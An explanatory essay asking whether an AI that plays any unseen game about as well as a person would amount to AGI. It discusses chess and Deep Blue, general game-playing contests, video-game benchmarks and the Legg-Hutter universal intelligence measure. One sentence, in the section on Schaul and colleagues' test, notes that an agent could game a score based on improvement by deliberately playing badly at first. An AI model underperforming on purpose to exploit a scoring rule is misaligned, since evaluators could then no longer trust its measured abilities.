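# Would a general game-playing agent signal human-level AI? The inference from broad tests to AGI

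## What a general game-playing agent is, and the lesson of chess

A general game-playing agent is a single AI system that can play many different games, including new ones, without anyone rebuilding it for each. Most famous game programs are specialised systems (the older phrase is "narrow AI"), which their makers build or train for a single family of tasks and which have little ability outside it. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, could play only chess. Some researchers want a general agent because they think it would be a sign of an AI with the intellectual range of a human being.

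Suppose a small studio finishes a new puzzle game and gives a program and a person an hour each to play it. Neither has played it before, and the program's developers have not seen it, so they cannot have built in any help for it. By the end of the hour, the program has got about as far as the person. The same thing then happens with a card game, a war game, and one new game after another. Is the program close to human-level intelligence in general, or has it only become very good at new games?

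The studio's puzzle is an unseen game, meaning that neither the system nor its developers had access to it before the test. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2010), used the phrase when it announced a competition to compare programs on "previously unseen games". The afternoon's contest is also a practice-free test, meaning that the games are unseen and the only knowledge of them a player may use is what the player learns during the test. If the studio fixed a set of such games and a scoring rule so that others could compare systems on them, it would have a benchmark.

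Researchers differ over how much information the program is given at the start. In "general game playing", it receives the rules. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (Sacré, 2025) describes agents that must interpret the rules of a new game and then learn to play it competently. Other proposals give the program only what a human player would see and hear. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015) suggested this for video games in *General Video Game Playing as a Benchmark for Human-Competitive AI*.

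### What "AGI" means

Human-level AI is usually called AGI, artificial general intelligence, in this debate. Here it means an AI with roughly the breadth of ability of a capable person. Other authors define it differently, and the definition changes what a run of good game results would be evidence for.

Some definitions of AGI emphasize breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires an AI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems across ten cognitive domains drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, including mathematics, memory, general knowledge, and reading and writing. François Chollet, who designed the ARC series of reasoning tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task proves little by itself, because a developer can produce it with enough training data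 or built-in knowledge. He proposed judging a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. OpenAI's charter (2018) defines AGI in economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

How strongly the program in the example counts as evidence of AGI depends on which of these definitions is used. Learning an unseen game about as fast as a person does is close to a direct measure of intelligence as Chollet defines it, at least within the range of games tested. It is only a partial test of breadth. Games can exercise planning, memory and spatial reasoning, but a program that handles every new puzzle might still write badly or know no chemistry. The evidence is even less direct under the economic definition. Hardly any employer pays for someone's first hour at an unfamiliar game,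 so a further argument is needed that the ability carries over to paid work.

The reverse is also possible. A company could train an AI on one occupation after another until it outperformed people at most paid jobs, and the AI might still do badly at the studio's puzzle game. Two people who agreed on all its test scores could still disagree about whether AGI had arrived, because the system would meet OpenAI's definition but earn little credit for intelligence under Chollet's account.

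### Chess as the first test case

Researchers drew a similar inference from chess decades before the current debate. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, pioneers of AI research, published *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*. They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They hedged with "would seem", and allowed that there might be a trick, a device that stood to human thought as the wheel stands to the leg: very effective, perhaps very simple, and quite unlike a person in its methods. Such a device could play excellent chess without teaching anyone anything about human thinking, but they saw no sign of one.

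Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made a bolder claim in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), though he labeled it "Speculation". He wrote that programs might come along that could beat anyone at chess, but they would not be just chess programs. They would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and liable to turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry. Newell, Shaw and Simon had said what a chess machine would seem to show, whereas Hofstadter claimed that only general intelligence could get to the top at chess, which a single counterexample could refute.

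The counterexample was IBM's program Deep Blue, which lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the program's design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The design combines a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which scores how good each position is.

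A toy case shows how they combine. Say the program can make move A or move B. After A, the opponent has two replies, leading to positions worth +3 and −5 to the program. After B, the replies lead to +1 and 0. A competent opponent will pick the reply that is worse for the program, so A is worth −5, B is worth 0, and the program plays B. This rule, called minimax, works the same way for any number of moves and replies. Deep Blue applied it on special-purpose hardware, examining well over a hundred million positions a second.

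The minimax rule is not specific to chess and would work as well for draughts. The chess knowledge was in the evaluation function, and people had supplied it by working out which features of a position matter. The winning machine therefore combined a general method that involved no understanding with human knowledge of chess, and neither looks much like general intelligence.

Most observers who thought about the machine reached that conclusion, with different emphases. After the match that Kasparov won, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that he already considered Hofstadter's prediction thoroughly disproved, since a program built on "the narrowest possible principles" could beat almost anyone and might soon beat everyone. Davis pointed out that Deep Blue could not learn or abstract, or even answer whether a bishop on a black square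 could ever reach a white one.

Yet Davis also thought Hofstadter "profoundly right" at a deeper level. Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game, seeing where the program was weak and exploiting it, and Davis held that this power of abstraction would matter just as much even if a later program overcame it at chess. He may well be right, but Hofstadter's speculation relied on winning at chess being a test for this power, which it isn't if a machine can win without it.

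Hofstadter later reacted with impatience. In a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess, but asks "so what?" and denies that we learn anything from it about how people play. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", put some of the blame on the researchers. In a passage reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* page, he recalls the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess is the Drosophila of AI, a reference to the fruit fly that geneticists used to study inheritance. McCarthy wrote that chess programs had reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He thought competition and commerce had pushed the science aside, and compared this to geneticists racing their fruit flies.

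The main doubts about chess as a test of intelligence were in print before the machine won. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described the loophole in 1958, Davis wrote while Kasparov was still unbeaten over a match, and the most careful statement of what was wrong with the test came out in 1992, five years before the result. So the familiar complaint that people call a task a mark of intelligence until a machine does it, and then change their minds, has little force against the general lesson, though it has some against Hofstadter, whose written expectation failed.

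### From one game to many

Barney Pell, then at the University of Cambridge, made that statement. In *METAGAME*, Pell (1992) argued that even if a program wins most of its games, that is not evidence that the program, as opposed to its programmer, is doing anything interesting. He illustrated this with a thought experiment, the Gamer's Dilemma. A researcher will soon receive the rules of some game and a fixed amount of time to write a program that plays it. The program will then face strong players, and the researcher's pay depends on how many games it wins. What advice could the experts in computer game-playing offer?

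If the game turns out to be chess, the researcher can follow the excellent advice to use the latest version of Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue. The advice is much less useful for a game that has no strong program yet. Brute-force search needs an evaluation function, and somebody has to analyse the game to write one. A program that stores and solves all possible positions also needs a person to work out first how to enumerate them and whether the computer can handle that many. Machine learning did not solve the problem either, since most learning programs of the time improved by watching or playing against opponents who were already good.

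Pell illustrated this last problem with the passed pawn, a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop on its way to becoming a queen. Getting one there takes many careful moves. Two beginner programs learning from each other will rarely manage it, so neither learns that passed pawns are valuable.

This part of the argument is out of date. Later programs taught themselves chess and Go by playing against themselves, as Plaat recounts, so a human expert is no longer necessary. But the larger difficulty remains. Such a program has replaced the expert's analysis with a vast amount of practice at one game, and its strength at that game is still little evidence of how it would handle the studio's puzzle on a first afternoon. The modern form of the inference therefore requires that the game be new and that nobody, human or machine, has prepared for it.

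Pell's remedy was a different contest, called Metagame. Programs would receive the rules of new games from a generator that anyone could inspect, then play one another without further help from their programmers. The games had to be varied enough that researchers could not analyse every possible one in advance and build that analysis into their programs.

General game playing gained its main institution in 2005, when an annual competition led from Stanford University began. Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, credit it with renewing interest in more general approaches to game playing. In a 2015 article in IEEE Spectrum, Michael Genesereth, a Stanford computer scientist, explained the motive much as Pell had, asking whether the intelligence is in the program that follows a recipe or in the programmer who invented it. The article traces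 the ambition back to 1958, the year of the Newell, Shaw and Simon paper, when McCarthy imagined an "advice taker" that could adapt to new situations from statements about its surroundings and goals. Genesereth hoped to extend the approach beyond games to the analysis of law and corporate rules.

Moving to many games did make programmers leave more of the work to the program. The winner in 2005, ClunePlayer, generated its own evaluation functions from the rules of each game, a job that human experts had done for Deep Blue. CadiaPlayer, which Sacré lists as champion in 2007, 2008 and 2012, chose its moves by Monte Carlo simulation. In its basic form, this method needs no expert or evaluation function. It plays a game out many times with random moves and favours the first moves that most often lead to a win.

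It also needs very little understanding. Pell anticipated this in *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games*, conceding that a naive but fast program might still beat more sophisticated ones within a restricted class of games.

The competition also pitted people against programs, in an event called "Carbon versus Silicon". The programs struggled in 2005, but according to IEEE Spectrum, people never beat them again in the next ten years. Taken literally, this means machines were outplaying people at unfamiliar games before 2015, yet the result did not persuade the field that AGI had arrived. Unlike a newcomer to the studio's puzzle, the programs were given the exact rules in a formal language, so they could compute the consequences of any move before making it. The games were also limited to those the language could describe.

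So testing on many games instead of one ruled out Deep Blue's approach, but it did not rule out every other shortcut. The inference now in dispute is a more demanding version of the one about chess. It holds that an AI has something close to human general intelligence if it can play any new game, with no practice beforehand, about as well as a person who is also new to it. Whether that follows depends on which games are used to represent "any new game", whether the AI has really had no practice, which people it has to match and under what conditions, and whether skill at new games brings other abilities with it. Anyone trying to predict when AGI will arrive also has to decide how far a pass should change the forecast.

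## The argument that playing any new game requires general intelligence

Lehman and Miikkulainen's 2015 proposal is the clearest short case for this inference. The two computer scientists, then at the University of Texas at Austin, wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a computer tries to convince people that it is human, usually in typed conversation. Programs that won Turing test contests relied on clever canned replies, and the contests had little connection to mainstream AI research. Lehman and Miikkulainen wanted an automatic test that nobody could pass by faking and that only "a powerful and general AI" could pass.

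### The test

A program would play a varied set of video games that the organisers had not announced. It would receive only the picture and sound that a human player gets and act only through simulated versions of the same joysticks and controllers. The organisers could also limit its reactions to human speed. Emulators, which are programs that imitate old consoles and computers, would let one modern machine run games from many systems.

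These restrictions went further than an earlier plan that Miikkulainen had helped to write. In *General Video Game Playing*, Levine, Congdon and colleagues described a contest with several tracks, some of which would let the program use a forward model, a simulator of the game for trying out moves before making them. Under the 2015 proposal, the program has no forward model and, like a person with a new game, has to work out which object on the screen it controls, what the game is about, and which sights and sounds mean that it is making progress.

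The organisers would rank the players on each game and average each player's ranks. A program would count as human-level if its average rank beat those of at least half the people who played the same games. A program could therefore pass despite doing very badly at some games. Suppose one program and ten people of about equal overall skill play ten games, and the program comes first in seven and last in three. Its average rank is (7 × 1 + 3 × 11) ÷ 10 = 4. The people average 6.2, so the program passes easily. If the three games it lost were the only ones that involved reading, it could pass without being able to read.

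### The argument, premise by premise

Lehman and Miikkulainen's reasoning consists of three premises and a conclusion:

1. Games as a whole call on nearly all human intellectual abilities.
2. The organisers draw the test games unpredictably from a large and varied set.
3. No shortcut works across the whole set.
4. So a system that passes has a wide range of human-level cognitive abilities.

Whether games call on nearly all human abilities depends partly on what counts as a game. Lehman and Miikkulainen say that text adventures need language, puzzle games need creative thinking, trivia games need knowledge, and modern role-playing games involve scripted social encounters. They add that the suite could also include computerised exams, such as intelligence tests. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) defines a game about as broadly, as any rule-based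 formal system with a measurable outcome that an agent can affect through its actions. A chemistry exam would qualify, so it is true almost by definition that games call on nearly all human abilities. But a random sample from a library of video games would almost never include a chemistry exam.

If "game" has its ordinary sense, the premise is empirical, and researchers can check it by rating what games demand. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI GameStore* for 100 games adapted from popular titles on the Apple App Store and Steam. Three annotators rated each game on seven abilities: visual processing, coordination in space and time, memory, planning, learning how the game's world works, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Many of the games required sophisticated use of several of these. But the seven abilities do not include language, mathematics or general knowledge,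 and the selection process favoured games that a person can play within a few minutes and with little specialist knowledge, which ruled out poker. The researchers acknowledge that their collection covers only a limited range of human games, mostly casual digital ones. Even if an agent could play all 100 without general intelligence, playing any game that people might make could easily require it.

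Ying and colleagues also defend the premise about games in general. They argue that people design games and pass them on partly to prepare themselves for life's challenges, so the space of all conceivable human games captures, in condensed form, the skills that life requires. This is a decent reason to expect games to exercise many useful abilities, but it is weaker support for the claim that they exercise "nearly all" of them. Societies also run schools and apprenticeships, presumably because play doesn't teach many of the skills people need.

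The organisers can make the premise of an unpredictable draw true by running the test properly. Lehman and Miikkulainen's description of the draw has a small tension, since they want the games to be both "chosen strategically" for diversity and randomly selected. The organisers could reconcile these aims by sorting the games by the abilities they need and then drawing at random within each group. A bigger difficulty is that Lehman and Miikkulainen's test uses existing commercial games, so a developer could have trained the program on any of them, even if the organisers keep the selection secret.

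The argument depends mostly on the claim that no shortcut works across the whole set of games. This is an empirical claim, and it is hard to establish because it denies that something exists. Lehman and Miikkulainen support it by pointing to the variety of games, which would make it "challenging (if not impossible)" to find simple exploits covering them all. That is a persuasive reason to doubt that a programmer could write a separate trick for each game, but a less persuasive reason to doubt that a single method could suit a great many games. Such methods exist for programs that know the rules. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had language models devise search algorithms and compared them with 15 established ones in more than 400 environments, including games held out from development.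 The new algorithms consistently rated at or near the top. Because they all relied on a forward model, which Lehman and Miikkulainen withhold, the result does not refute the claim, but it suggests that the claim would be false if they supplied one.

Another question is what counts as a "shortcut". The search method that won at chess clearly does, because it is useless without a known set of rules. But it would be odd to call a single method a shortcut if it could learn any game from its picture and sound in one afternoon, however simple the method was. Anything that learns so well already has much of what people mean by general intelligence.

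The final step is to infer that a program that wins the games has the abilities people use to win them. Levine and colleagues stated the underlying assumption, which is that the value of a player's result directly reflects the intellectual effort behind it and so indicates the player's general level of intelligence. This is roughly reasonable for people, although quick reflexes also help. For machines, it holds only if the premise about shortcuts does, because a program can get the same result by a different method, as Deep Blue did.

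### From a wide range of abilities to AGI

Even if every premise is true, "a wide range" of abilities may be narrower than the range AGI requires. Lehman and Miikkulainen switch between the two with little comment.

In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) tried to describe the breadth of human-level intelligence by listing 14 areas of human competence, each with several parts. The list includes touch, smell and tool use, which no test that runs through a screen and a controller can measure. A defender of the games test can reply that smell has little to do with intelligence, and many definitions of AGI do leave it out. Some of the other entries, such as forming new concepts and organising other people, are harder to dismiss. A game could in principle test these, but it would probably have to run for far longer than an afternoon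 and include human participants.

Games also leave out most of the work of deciding what the problem is. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, distinguishes well-structured problems, which have a definite goal and a fixed set of moves, from ill-structured ones, where someone first has to settle what would count as a solution. Chess is well-structured, while protecting Venice from rising water is ill-structured because people must first choose between building flood barriers, raising the city and cutting carbon emissions. A new video game falls somewhere in between, since the player may not know the goal at first. But its designer has set a goal that the player can find, which nobody has done for Venice.

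The ability to play any new game may also be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient for it. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* argues that an AI that cannot handle a new video game, which is a simplified and controlled environment, is unlikely to cope with the real world. If so, failing the test counts against AGI. It does not follow that passing establishes AGI, just as passing an eye test is not enough to qualify someone as a pilot, even though failing one can rule them out.

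Roitblat regards inferring general intelligence from a passed test as a logical fallacy, affirming the consequent. The fallacy has the form "if a system is generally intelligent, it will pass; it passed; so it is generally intelligent". In his example, you can't tell who took the cookies just from the fact that they are missing. He is right about anyone who argues only that a generally intelligent system would pass. But Lehman and Miikkulainen also try to rule out other explanations for a pass, with their premise about shortcuts. Their argument is valid if they rule out every other explanation. In practice that will never happen, so a pass can at most make general ability more likely, by an amount that depends on how thoroughly people have looked for other explanations.

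The necessity claim also has a weakness, because a program can fail the test for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. A blind person would fail a test made up of pictures on a screen, but that would be no reason to doubt their general intelligence. An AI that works only with text might fail for the same reason. The organisers would learn little from a failure unless they checked that the program could perceive the game.

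### Other versions of the test

Adams and colleagues had described nearly the same test three years before Lehman and Miikkulainen, as one of seven scenarios on a road map to AGI. In "General Video-Game Learning", a program receives video and sound, acts through a controller, and has no access to the game's internal workings. It must succeed at a wide range of games, including some that its developers did not know before the competition. The games could become harder, from ones even simpler than Pong to three-dimensional shooters such as Half-Life. The organisers would record the program's score and, unlike under the 2015 scoring rule, how long it takes to learn each game. They would also turn the score into a signal of pleasure or pain that the program receives as it plays. Lehman and Miikkulainen mention direct access to the score only as a way to make contests easier, since the program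 then doesn't have to work out what counts as progress.

The road map's most useful addition is to treat video games as only one of several test scenarios. The others include a robot or virtual agent at preschool, a program working through a school reading curriculum, and a robot that enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee. The most demanding standard, from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, is automating most of the jobs that people do for pay. Adams and colleagues suggest that a system's creators could fairly say they were almost at AGI if it did well on tasks covering 90 percent of the competency areas, in several of the scenarios. High scores at video games alone would not justify that claim.

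They also describe a "big switch statement" approach that can cheat any long list of tasks, in which developers write a separate narrow program for each task and add a simple selector that picks the right one. Unknown games make this harder because developers can't write a program for a game they don't know about. Even so, the researchers say that their criteria are most likely neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI.

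Vinay K. Chaudhri, who formerly led AI research at SRI International, proposed a version that depends on language. In Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange*, he calls it the Gardner test, after Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical games for the magazine. The organisers reveal the rules of a strategy game only when play begins, and they give them in plain English rather than the formal language used in older general game playing contests. The program must play without human help, be able to master any strategy game, and never break a rule.

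Reading rules in English is a useful addition to the test, because people explain most games to each other in words. But the program no longer has to discover the rules, which is much of the difficulty in Lehman and Miikkulainen's test. The proposed starting set also includes Connect Four and Hex, whose rules and strategies will be in any large language model's training data. New games would be better, and *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) shows one way to get them. A language model writes rule books for two-player games and is prompted to make them unlike Go, Nim, tic-tac-toe or chess. It is also prompted to make them simple to code and quick to finish, however, so the results cover a narrow part of what people play.

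Perfect obedience to the rules may be weaker evidence of general intelligence than Chaudhri hopes. People often make illegal moves in unfamiliar games, so flawless play is not a mark of human intelligence, and it can be easy for a program. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model turns a game's English rules and a few sample games into a simulator written in code. The system tests the code against the sample games, returns any errors to the model for repair, and uses conventional search to choose its moves. It was tested on ten games, four of them newly invented, and in nine it matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. If the translation is correct, the simulator lists only legal moves, so the program can't break a rule. Chaudhri's test doesn't provide the sample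 games this approach needs, but the result suggests that a program might pass by reading the rules, writing code and using ordinary search for strategy. Passing this way might still show some general ability, because turning any set of rules into working code is a fairly general and economically valuable skill.

Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) argue in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* that giving a program a perfect model of the game already solves a large part of the problem. They want games whose rules change without warning. In one of their examples, the rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop or a king during a game of chess. In a more extreme one, an agent that has learned backgammon but has never seen checkers must switch to checkers with the pieces that are left.

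"Knightian uncertainty" is a term from economics for situations in which people have no basis for calculating probabilities. A backgammon player does not know the next roll of the dice but does know the odds. A player who is new to a game doesn't know how good each move is but can find out by playing more. Samothrakis and colleagues define a Knightian game as one in which the effects of actions, the rewards, and the sets of available actions and observations can all change abruptly at any point. The player does not even know which games are possible, so experience under the old rules may be useless under the new ones.

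This is the most demanding version, and it directly addresses the premise about shortcuts, since neither a stored strategy nor a ready-made simulator still works when the rules change. But the proposed benchmark is less demanding than the definition. An agent trains on ordinary chess, moves on to chess variants, and then has to play poker or backgammon after 5 to 10 demonstration runs. The game changes only between stages, never during play, and the agent has examples to learn from. The proposal also gives no human result for comparison, so it is unclear how well people would do.

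An American defence research programme had already tried surprise changes within a single game. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes an agent built for that programme to play Monopoly with novelties injected into the game. Its relatively simple method outperformed the other entries in an independent evaluation. A specialised system can therefore cope with surprises inside the game it was built for, so the move to a completely different game is probably the more informative part of the Knightian proposal.

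Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, make a similar argument but draw a more careful conclusion. They propose games whose rules or objectives are hidden from the player or change during play, and they call the rapid adaptation these games require "a critical component" of AGI, not the whole of it. AI systems already do well when the hidden rules stay fixed. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, invented 20 text games with odd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Over repeated attempts, the best AI agent reached an average peak score of 80.1, compared with 84.3 for the best human player.

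### Easier contests and the chess precedent

Lehman and Miikkulainen worried that their full test might be too hard to be useful, because researchers can't tell which ideas are helping if every program does very badly. They suspected that conversation contests had this problem. They therefore suggested starting with games for young children, running separate contests for different genres, and giving programs "crutches", such as the score or the kind of information earlier contests had supplied.

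They also saw the danger in this and cited chess as a warning. Easier contests could repeat what happened with chess on a small scale, because each simplification removes some of the variety or uncertainty that makes shortcuts hard to find. A contest limited to platform games may reward a program that is good only at platform games, and a contest that supplies a forward model lets programs rely on search again.

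Their answer was that organisers should keep rebalancing the contests between generality and tractability, and should care more about the original aim of measuring human-level intelligence than about applying the test rigidly. This is sensible advice for a research programme, but it makes the result harder to use as evidence. If the organisers can revise the test whenever a win seems to come from a shortcut rather than intelligence, a win counts only after they have ruled out a shortcut, and that requires the same judgement about intelligence that the test was supposed to replace.

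## Which games to test and how to weigh them

Nobody can test an AI on every game, so the organisers have to choose some games and decide how much each one counts. Both decisions can change which programs pass. Counting all games equally, as Lehman and Miikkulainen's scoring rule does, doesn't make a test neutral. If 60 of the 100 games in a test are platform games, a program's result depends mostly on how well it plays platform games. A more principled approach would be to define the complete set of games, decide how much each should count, and treat the score on any practical test as an estimate of the weighted total for the complete set.

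### A weight for every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, did this for a set that includes far more than games. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives its next action.
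- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter require that this total never exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on which computer runs the program, so someone has to fix one in advance, the "reference machine".
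- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means adding up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate.
- Υ is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Unequal weighting also answers an old objection to the idea of general intelligence. According to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, all problem-solving methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because its weights are not uniform. But this means that the measure depends heavily on how the weights are chosen.

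Suppose there are only three environments: a button game that takes 1 bit to describe, a coin game that takes 2 bits, and a maze that takes 10. (Real games take far more.) Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/1,024. Agent A is perfect at the button and coin games and gets nothing in the maze, so it scores 0.5 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.75. Agent B gets half marks in the button and coin games and full marks in the maze, so it scores 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.001, or about 0.376.

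Agent A therefore scores twice as high as B, although only B can solve the maze. Solving it adds about a thousandth of a point to an agent's score. Improving the result in the button game by one percentage point adds five times as much.

Schaul and colleagues defend the weighting by replying that there are many more complex games than simple ones, so the complex games together carry substantial weight. This helps B only to a limited extent, because the weights can't add up to more than 1. The button and coin games already account for 0.75, which leaves room for at most 256 games of 10 bits. Even if B got full marks in all 256 and A got nothing, B would score 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625 and still lose.

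*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the more general complaint that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The figure of 100 looks like an illustration, since the real cut-off depends on the reference machine. But there must be a cut-off, because the weights have a finite sum and so sufficiently complex environments together add almost nothing to the score.

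The formula gives more weight to games with short descriptions, but some of these are very hard. The rules of Go fit into a few lines, and people spend their lives studying it. Legg and Hutter also describe an extremely complex environment that is easy because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They illustrate it with a typical intelligence test question, which gives the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next one. Nearly everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next number is 58. The test counts 10 as correct and so rewards people for assuming the simpler rule. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents for the same habit.

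The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging decisions across a wide range of environments but reject this use of Occam's razor. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simple environments are more likely than complex ones, and they add that people differ enormously over what "simple" means. Legg and Hutter can answer the second objection, since K has an exact definition once someone fixes the reference machine. The first is harder to answer, because the razor is advice about choosing between explanations of the same data, and someone can follow it consistently without thinking that button games matter more than mazes.

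The measure captures what was wrong with chess as a test. Deep Blue would score very low because it does well in only one fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude agent would beat it just by keeping a table of which actions have paid off. But they do not know how well a person would score. Because much of the human brain specialises in processing human senses, they speculate that people might not do especially well compared with some machine learning algorithms. A high Υ would therefore be evidence that an agent is general, but not that its abilities are close to a person's.

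### Drawing games from a description language

No program can compute K for every environment, so the formula cannot serve directly as a test. Schaul and colleagues proposed a practical version. They restricted the environments to games written in a game description language, a notation in which a short text specifies a complete game, and replaced K with a computable quantity, the length of the game's description plus the logarithm of its running time.

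With logarithms to base 2, a game with a 20-bit description that runs for 1,024 steps has a complexity of 30. Doubling the running time adds as much complexity as one more bit of description. If the game comes with a fixed opponent, the opponent's program counts as part of the game, so chess against Deep Blue is more complex than chess against a beginner.

The organisers then draw games at random, with each game's chance of selection proportional to 2^(−complexity), so the button game would come up 512 times as often as the maze. Because simple games already appear more often, the organisers can take a plain average of the agent's scores. They can stop at any point, and the estimate becomes more accurate the more games they draw.

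For each game, the agent has a fixed amount of time and decides how to divide it between learning and evaluation. Rewards during the learning phase do not count, and the agent cannot return to that phase after leaving it. Schaul and colleagues considered scoring agents on their improvement between early and late attempts instead, but an agent could exploit that rule by deliberately playing badly at first.

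One objection is that most random games would be meaningless, with many impossible to win and many others impossible to lose. Schaul and colleagues reply that this does not bias the ranking much, since every agent fails the impossible games and every agent with minimal intelligence learns the trivial ones. They are right about the order of the agents, but the meaningless games shrink the gaps between their scores. If only one game in 100 separates good players from bad ones, a person who wins all of those games and a program that loses all of them will differ by only one percentage point. Schaul and colleagues suggest rescaling the scores or screening the games beforehand, and either would help.

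The choice of language is a more serious problem, because it determines which games are likely to come up. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of the Stanford competition but six lines in Ludi, a more specialised language for board games. That difference matters a great deal when each extra bit of description halves a game's chance of selection. Another language can describe only games that resemble Pac-Man. Schaul and colleagues concede that a test in a narrow language would mostly measure the skills that its games need. They recommend several competitions with different languages rather than a single definitive test.

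### The choice of reference machine

The choice of reference machine affects Legg and Hutter's formula in the same way that the choice of description language affects the practical test. Legg and Veness (2011) faced this choice in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, where they built a working version of the formula that tests agents on randomly generated programs. They explain that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that can be described compactly using lists, and one resembling Prolog, a language for logic, to environments with logical rules. They chose a very simple machine, which would give more weight to small abstract puzzles like those in some intelligence tests.

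The choice of machine can reverse the ranking of two agents, even though it is usually said to matter little for Kolmogorov complexity. A program for one machine can run on another with the help of a translator, so changing machines alters K by no more than the length of the translator. But even a few bits of K make a large difference to the weights. Suppose a new machine needs 1 bit to describe the maze and 10 bits to describe the button game. Agent A now scores about 0.251 and Agent B about 0.625, so their ranking has reversed although neither agent has changed.

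Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how extreme such reversals can be. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, which achieves the highest possible Υ on its own reference machine. AIXI can score close to the minimum on another machine, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum on a machine chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter had helped to create, is "entirely subjective".

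The proof about AIXI uses an environment built around AIXI's first move. An agent that starts with that move gets no reward from then on, and an agent that starts with any other move gets the full reward forever. Some machine gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. Under that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different move scores at least 0.999. The proof for the agent that does nothing is similar. The dominant environment behaves normally until the agent does something, then stops all rewards for good.

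An obvious reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that rankings could change with the machine, and they suggested allowing only simple ones. They expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. This may well be true, since Leike and Hutter's result concerns the worst case and does not show that two sensible machines would rank any agents of practical interest differently.

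But defenders still have to say which machines are sensible. They could require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one. Leike and Hutter point out that this only shifts the problem to choosing the standard machine. The rule might also fail to exclude the rigged machines, because if the rigging leaves ordinary environments roughly a thousandth of the weight, a translator of about ten bits is enough in one direction.

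Legg and Veness mention another defence, that a very powerful agent will do well on any machine if it can first train on sample environments. This defence doesn't apply if the test allows no practice.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* compares agents without numerical weights. The comparison depends only on which agent does better in each environment, not by how much. With infinitely many environments, however, someone has to specify which groups of them are large enough to decide the comparison. Different specifications can favor different agents, so the method replaces the arbitrary choice of weights with another arbitrary choice.

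The weights don't matter when one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because it then ranks higher on any machine. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens across all computable environments, since for any agent one can construct an environment that rewards it and punishes its rival. But it can happen in a finite set of actual games. A program that matched people on every one of 100 games would pass under any weighting, though critics could still dispute the choice of games. Organisers therefore have good reason to publish the result for each game as well as the average.

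A more promising reply is to stop looking for a neutral machine. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge is weighted by how likely an agent is to meet it. They did not attempt this because such a machine would be far harder to develop.

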